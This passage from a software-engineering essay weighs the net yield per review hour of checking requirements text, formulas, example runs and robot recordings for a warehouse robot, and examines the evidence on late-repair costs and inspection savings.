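The warehouse team can spend its limited review hours on the written requirements, the formulas, example runs or recordings of the trained robot. It can't choose by detection rates alone, because a reviewer may take too long to find each error or may find errors that the next test would have found anyway.

### Net yield

A better quantity to compare is the net yield, the number of errors a review removes per person-hour that would otherwise have stayed in the system:

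net yield = (errors present × detection rate × share that no later check would catch) ÷ hours

Some errors matter more than others, so a team can give each one a weight. *Experience with Fagan's Inspection Method* (Doolan, 1992) counted 25 minor defects as one major defect, and one defect that would have made the software useless as ten major defects. The review hours should also include time spent dismissing false alarms. *A Literature Survey of the Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques* (Wagner, 2006) uses a fuller model that includes the probability that a defect ever causes a failure.

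Suppose the team has 100 requirements and already runs ordinary tests before release. It can add one review, and every error has a weight of 1. The inputs are a mixture of published figures and assumptions:

- **Errors present:** The text has 22, the rate at Bosch for incorrect, incomplete, ambiguous and inconsistent requirements (438 reports on about 2,000 requirements). The formulas add 17, GPT 5.2's error rate on real requirements. The reward adds 40, which is an assumption.
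- **Later checks:** Tests catch 47% of errors, the median in Wagner's survey, and miss 53%.
- **Detection rates:** For the text, 30% is Wagner's median for inspections. For formulas, 50% is an assumption. For examples, the rate is 42%, because TiCoder's users judged 84% of programs correctly after seeing tests, and half of all errors are assumed to make the candidate formulas disagree. For recordings of the robot, 20% is an assumption.
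- **Hours:** Wagner gives about one 300-word page an hour as the best reading speed, so 100 requirements of 30 words take 10 hours. Formulas are assumed to take the same. Examples take 8 hours at TiCoder's 284 seconds per task, plus an assumed 7 hours to prepare them. Recordings take an assumed 20 minutes per requirement.
- **False alarms:** The students who reviewed the taxi requirements reported about two for every three real defects. At an assumed 15 minutes each, they add 10 minutes per real error found.

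| Review | Errors present | Detection rate | Missed by later checks | Net errors removed | Hours | Net yield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text | 22 | 30% | 53% | 3.5 | 11.1 | 0.32 |
| Formulas | 17 | 50% | 53% | 4.5 | 11.4 | 0.39 |
| Examples | 39 | 42% | 53% | 8.7 | 17.7 | 0.49 |
| Trained system | 42 | 20% | 100% | 8.4 | 34.7 | 0.24 |

(The trained system contains 79 errors in all, but the tests have already removed 47% of them by the time anyone watches the recordings.)

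Examples come first because a manager who judges an example run can expose an error in either the text or the formula, while someone who compares the formula with its text can find only translation errors. Watching recordings can reveal errors from every step, including the reward, but it is slow.

### Which guesses matter

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

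| Changed input | Text | Formulas | Examples | Trained system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Tests catch no errors in the text | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| The formulas add 5 errors instead of 17 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Candidates disagree on 20% of errors, not 50% | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Recordings take 5 minutes per requirement, not 20 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
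| Dismissing a false alarm takes an hour | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

The second row is realistic for a team that derives its tests from the requirements. Such a team gains more from reviewing the text than from reviewing the formulas. Better translators also shift the advantage toward reviewing the text, because they leave fewer errors in the formulas.

Reviewing examples removes the most errors per hour, but reviewing formulas would remove more if the candidate translations disagreed on fewer than about 39% of the errors. That share is the least certain input to the estimate, because models often make the same mistake. Reviewing recordings would remove the most if it took less than about nine minutes per requirement, which may be possible if software picks out the moments when someone is in the aisle.

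Weighting errors by severity can also change the order. Reading the text ties with examples if an error in the text counts as much as five and a half translation errors. Recordings tie with examples if a reward error counts three times as much as any other error. A team worried mainly about the robot hitting someone could easily choose a weight like that.

Published times for reviewing specifications would replace some of these guesses, but the available ones cover only parts of the job. Ma and colleagues' engineers, for instance, needed at most about 46 seconds to repair each faulty formula, but that excludes the time spent searching.

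### Does late repair cost more?

The net yield excludes any error that a later test would have caught, so it undervalues early review if late repairs take longer. In the example, the text review finds 6.6 errors, and tests would have caught about three of them anyway. In Wagner's survey, removing a defect took an average of about 1 hour after a requirements review, 8 hours in system testing and 27 hours after release. Finding those three errors early would save about 23 hours of repair, twice the time the review takes.

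Many engineers believe the difference is much larger. In 1981, the software engineer Barry Boehm published cost data from IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs. A common summary of his figures is that a requirements error costs 5 times as much to fix in design as in the requirements phase, 10 times as much in coding and 50 times as much in testing. Boehm and Basili later gave a rule that repair after delivery is often 100 times more expensive, as repeated on a University of Washington course page (*Bohem/Basili rules of thumb*). Wilson (2021) writes in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* that he had taught this steep rise in cost for over twenty years and found it in all four of the textbooks he still owned.

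There is less evidence for the belief than the number of citations suggests. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016), Menzies, Nichols and colleagues traced nearly every citation back to Boehm's book or related work. They also checked nine sets of cost ratios that a 2004 NASA report lists as study results. Only Boehm's came from real project data, and four were fictitious examples.

The same nine rows appear in Berry (2022), in *Writing code during requirements determination*, a set of lecture slides that argues for early repair. The slides average them and get a 177-fold increase by the testing phase. One row, which gives a 1,000-fold increase without any data, accounts for more than half of that. Without it, the average is 74. Berry also lists the Bosch project, where the increase was only 6.7-fold. (Even that seems to start from the earliest of the late repairs, since Bosch had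 no repair hours for errors found in requirements reviews.)

### The 171 projects

Menzies and colleagues then looked for the effect in 171 projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers logged their time in minutes and recorded the phases in which each defect arose and was removed. The table shows the minutes per defect for errors that arose in the requirements phase.

| Where the team removed the error | Median | Nine in ten took no longer than |
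| --- | --- | --- |
| Requirements review | 13 | 42 |
| Design inspection | 9 | 38 |
| Unit test | 10 | 40 |
| Integration test | 33 | 95 |
| System test | 24 | 126 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Across all the phases the researchers compared, the only significant difference was a threefold increase for planning errors found in unit tests. With these medians, finding three errors at the requirements review instead of in system testing would save about half an hour, not 23 hours.

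The results rule out a 50-fold increase in repair time in these projects, but not a modest one. The median for system testing is nearly twice that for the requirements review, and the slowest tenth of repairs took three times as long. Repair times varied so much that a twofold increase could easily have gone undetected. They also include the time spent finding each defect, because the researchers divided the total time spent in a review or test by the number of defects it removed. A review that finds few defects therefore has a high time per defect, which could hide part of any increase in repair time.

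All 171 projects used the Team Software Process, in which developers check their own work against a personal checklist, colleagues inspect it and a trained coach checks the records. Two of the four researchers worked for the institute that promotes the process. The researchers argue that it mainly improves record-keeping and is not a radical enough change to eliminate a widespread problem. But they describe it as built primarily to reduce risk, and they don't claim that their findings extend beyond it. The teams removed 44% of defects before coding began. If the early reviews caught most of the requirements errors that affected many parts of the system, those left for system testing would have been easier to fix.

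The sample has no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much of the result comes from the process. Project size could explain just as much of it. The median project had a team of six and lasted 61 days, which leaves little time for other work to build on a mistake. Boehm's own data also showed a much flatter curve for small projects. The researchers tried dividing the sample by type of project, but the largest group had only 17 projects. They also had no data on repairs after delivery, where the older claims are most dramatic.

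Other data suggest a real but moderate increase. In *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake*, Jones analysed 7,000 defects from one safety-critical project and found that repair time grew roughly with the square root of the number of phases between the mistake and its discovery. On that curve, an error found four phases later takes twice as long to fix as one found a single phase later. Engineers from Toshiba and IBM have reported ratios above 100 for large projects after delivery, but Menzies and colleagues could not get the underlying data.

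Wagner's averages are also inconclusive, because they compare all the defects found at each stage, and the ones that survive until system testing may be harder to fix. An 8-hour repair during system testing doesn't show that the same error would have taken an hour to fix at the start.

For the warehouse robot, the amount of work a late correction takes probably depends on how the monitor and reward were made. If software generates both from the formula, the correction may take a few minutes of an engineer's time and another training run. If an engineer tuned the reward by hand, they have to tune it again.

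### What inspections save and what they cost

Some studies report enormous savings from inspections, which are formal reviews by a team. Porter, Siy and Votta (1995), in *A Review of Software Inspections*, argue that such studies overstate the benefits by making one or more of four assumptions:

- Every defect the inspection finds would otherwise have reached the customer.
- Inspections find the same kinds of defects as tests. In one set of more than 100 code inspections, 60% of the issues had no effect on how the software ran, so no test would have found them.
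- Each defect found shortens testing. In the researchers' experience, testers run the same tests whether or not anyone has inspected the code.
- New tools don't change the balance.

Doolan makes the first assumption in a study of a software group at Shell. Panels inspected 11 requirements specifications, spending 2.2 person-hours and finding two or three defects per page. About half the defects were major, meaning that they would have led to a fault report, which took about a week of work to handle. Doolan concluded that each hour of inspection saved nearly 30 hours. If tests would have caught 47% of the defects before release, and fixing those had taken no extra work, the saving would drop to about 16 hours.

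A smaller saving can disappear. At Hewlett-Packard, inspections took 90 hours and found 12 critical and 78 noncritical defects. The company estimated that each critical defect would have taken 20 hours to find in system testing and each noncritical one 6 hours of maintenance, for a net saving of 618 hours. But Porter and colleagues point out that earlier tests in the same project found and fixed defects in about 6 hours each. At that rate, the 12 critical defects would have taken 72 hours, less than the inspections took. Only the noncritical defects would then justify the inspections, and a tool might have found some of those.

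Porter and colleagues also think most studies understate the costs of inspection, because they count working hours but not delay, which can lose customers to a competitor. One release of an AT&T telephone switch required about 1,500 inspections, each with four or more participants. The researchers estimate that scheduling and holding them lengthened development from 60 weeks to 70.

In *Determining Inspection Cost-Effectiveness by Combining Project Data and Expert Opinion*, Freimut, Briand and Vollei give a partial answer to where review saves the most work. Their model estimates how many defects each later check would have caught, allowing for one early defect turning into several. It subtracts the effort spent on inspection from the rework effort avoided, then divides the result by all the rework effort that would have been needed without the inspection. At a Siemens division that developed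 mobile communication systems, this net saving averaged 67% for the initial analysis documents, 47% for designs and 12% for code.

This deals with the assumption that every defect would have reached the customer, but not with delay. Many of the inputs also came from interviews with 23 of the division's experts, who had to estimate how long late repairs take. If they shared the common belief that late repair is very expensive, their estimates would favour early inspection.

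Siy and Votta later reported in *Does the Modern Code Inspection Have Value?* (2001) that fixing the issues no test would reveal, again 60% of the total, makes code easier to understand and change. Similarly, a reviewer who rewrites an awkward requirement may prevent a mistake in a later version. The net yield omits this benefit because it counts only errors already present.

### What software can check first

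Reviewers should not spend time on errors that a program can find in seconds. The aisle rule and the rules around it could contain all of the following errors.

| Error | Cheapest way to find it |
| --- | --- |
| Two requirements contradict each other | A solver checks them together |
| The formula lacks "always" | The monitor reports a final "true" on the first test run |
| Strong until requires people to leave | Software that builds controllers reports that none can guarantee it |
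| "Clear" has two readings | Software finds a run that separates them, and the manager judges it |
| The penalty for moving is too low | The manager picks the better of two runs, and software compares their total rewards |
| Nobody is called if a person stays in the aisle | Someone who knows the warehouse thinks of it |

A solver is particularly useful for finding contradictions like the one among 16 requirements at Bosch, because it can check many requirements at once. Only the people who want the system can then decide which requirement should change. They also have to supply the needs that nobody wrote down.

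An automatic check lowers the value of human review for the same errors. If a language model first removes half of the formula errors, the net yield of reading the formulas drops from 0.39 to 0.21, while the yield of reading the text stays at 0.32.

The share of errors a tool finds can be misleading. Wagner describes a test in which three tools that search Java code for bugs found 81% of the known defects, but only 22% of the most severe ones. On average, 66% of their warnings were false, and somebody had to read the code to identify them. These tools are old, but the same could happen with specifications, where software can detect a missing operator more easily than a missing requirement.

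### Sending reviewers where models disagree

Software can also flag the requirements people should read first. Several models translate each requirement, a solver groups the equivalent formulas, and reviewers start with the requirements that produced more than one group.

Suppose the models disagree on 30 of the 100 requirements, and those 30 contain 12 of the 17 formula errors. Under the same assumptions, reviewing only those 30 gives a net yield of 0.80 errors per hour, about double the yield of reading all the formulas. Reviewing the other 70, which contain five errors, yields only 0.18 per hour.

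Those five could still be the most dangerous, because every model made the same mistake and no automatic comparison will expose it. The strong aisle formula could easily be among them. The team might check a random sample of the formulas on which the models agree. But if it reads 20 of the 70 and detects half of the errors it sees, it has a 46% chance of finding nothing, so one clean sample is weak evidence. A team that keeps the results from many projects would gradually learn how far it can trust agreement between its models.

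Models tend to repeat a mistake wherever the same wording occurs, so sampling by type of sentence may be better than sampling at random. If a dozen requirements contain "until" and the models translate all of them with strong until, a reviewer who checks one can correct them all. A random sample of 20 would probably include a few of them, but the reviewer might treat each as a separate error.

Overlap between the errors that human reviewers find can also help decide whether another hour is worthwhile. Porter and colleagues describe a method called capture-recapture, which biologists use to count animals. If one reviewer finds six errors, another finds five, and three of these are the same, the simplest version estimates the total as 6 × 5 ÷ 3 = 10. The two have found eight between them, so about two are left. The method works poorly when each reviewer finds only a few errors, as they do here.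 It also gives too low a total if some errors are easy for everyone to find, because the reviewers then overlap more than they would by chance. For example, if two engineers both notice the missing stopping time and both overlook the person who never leaves, they would conclude that the aisle rule has no errors left.
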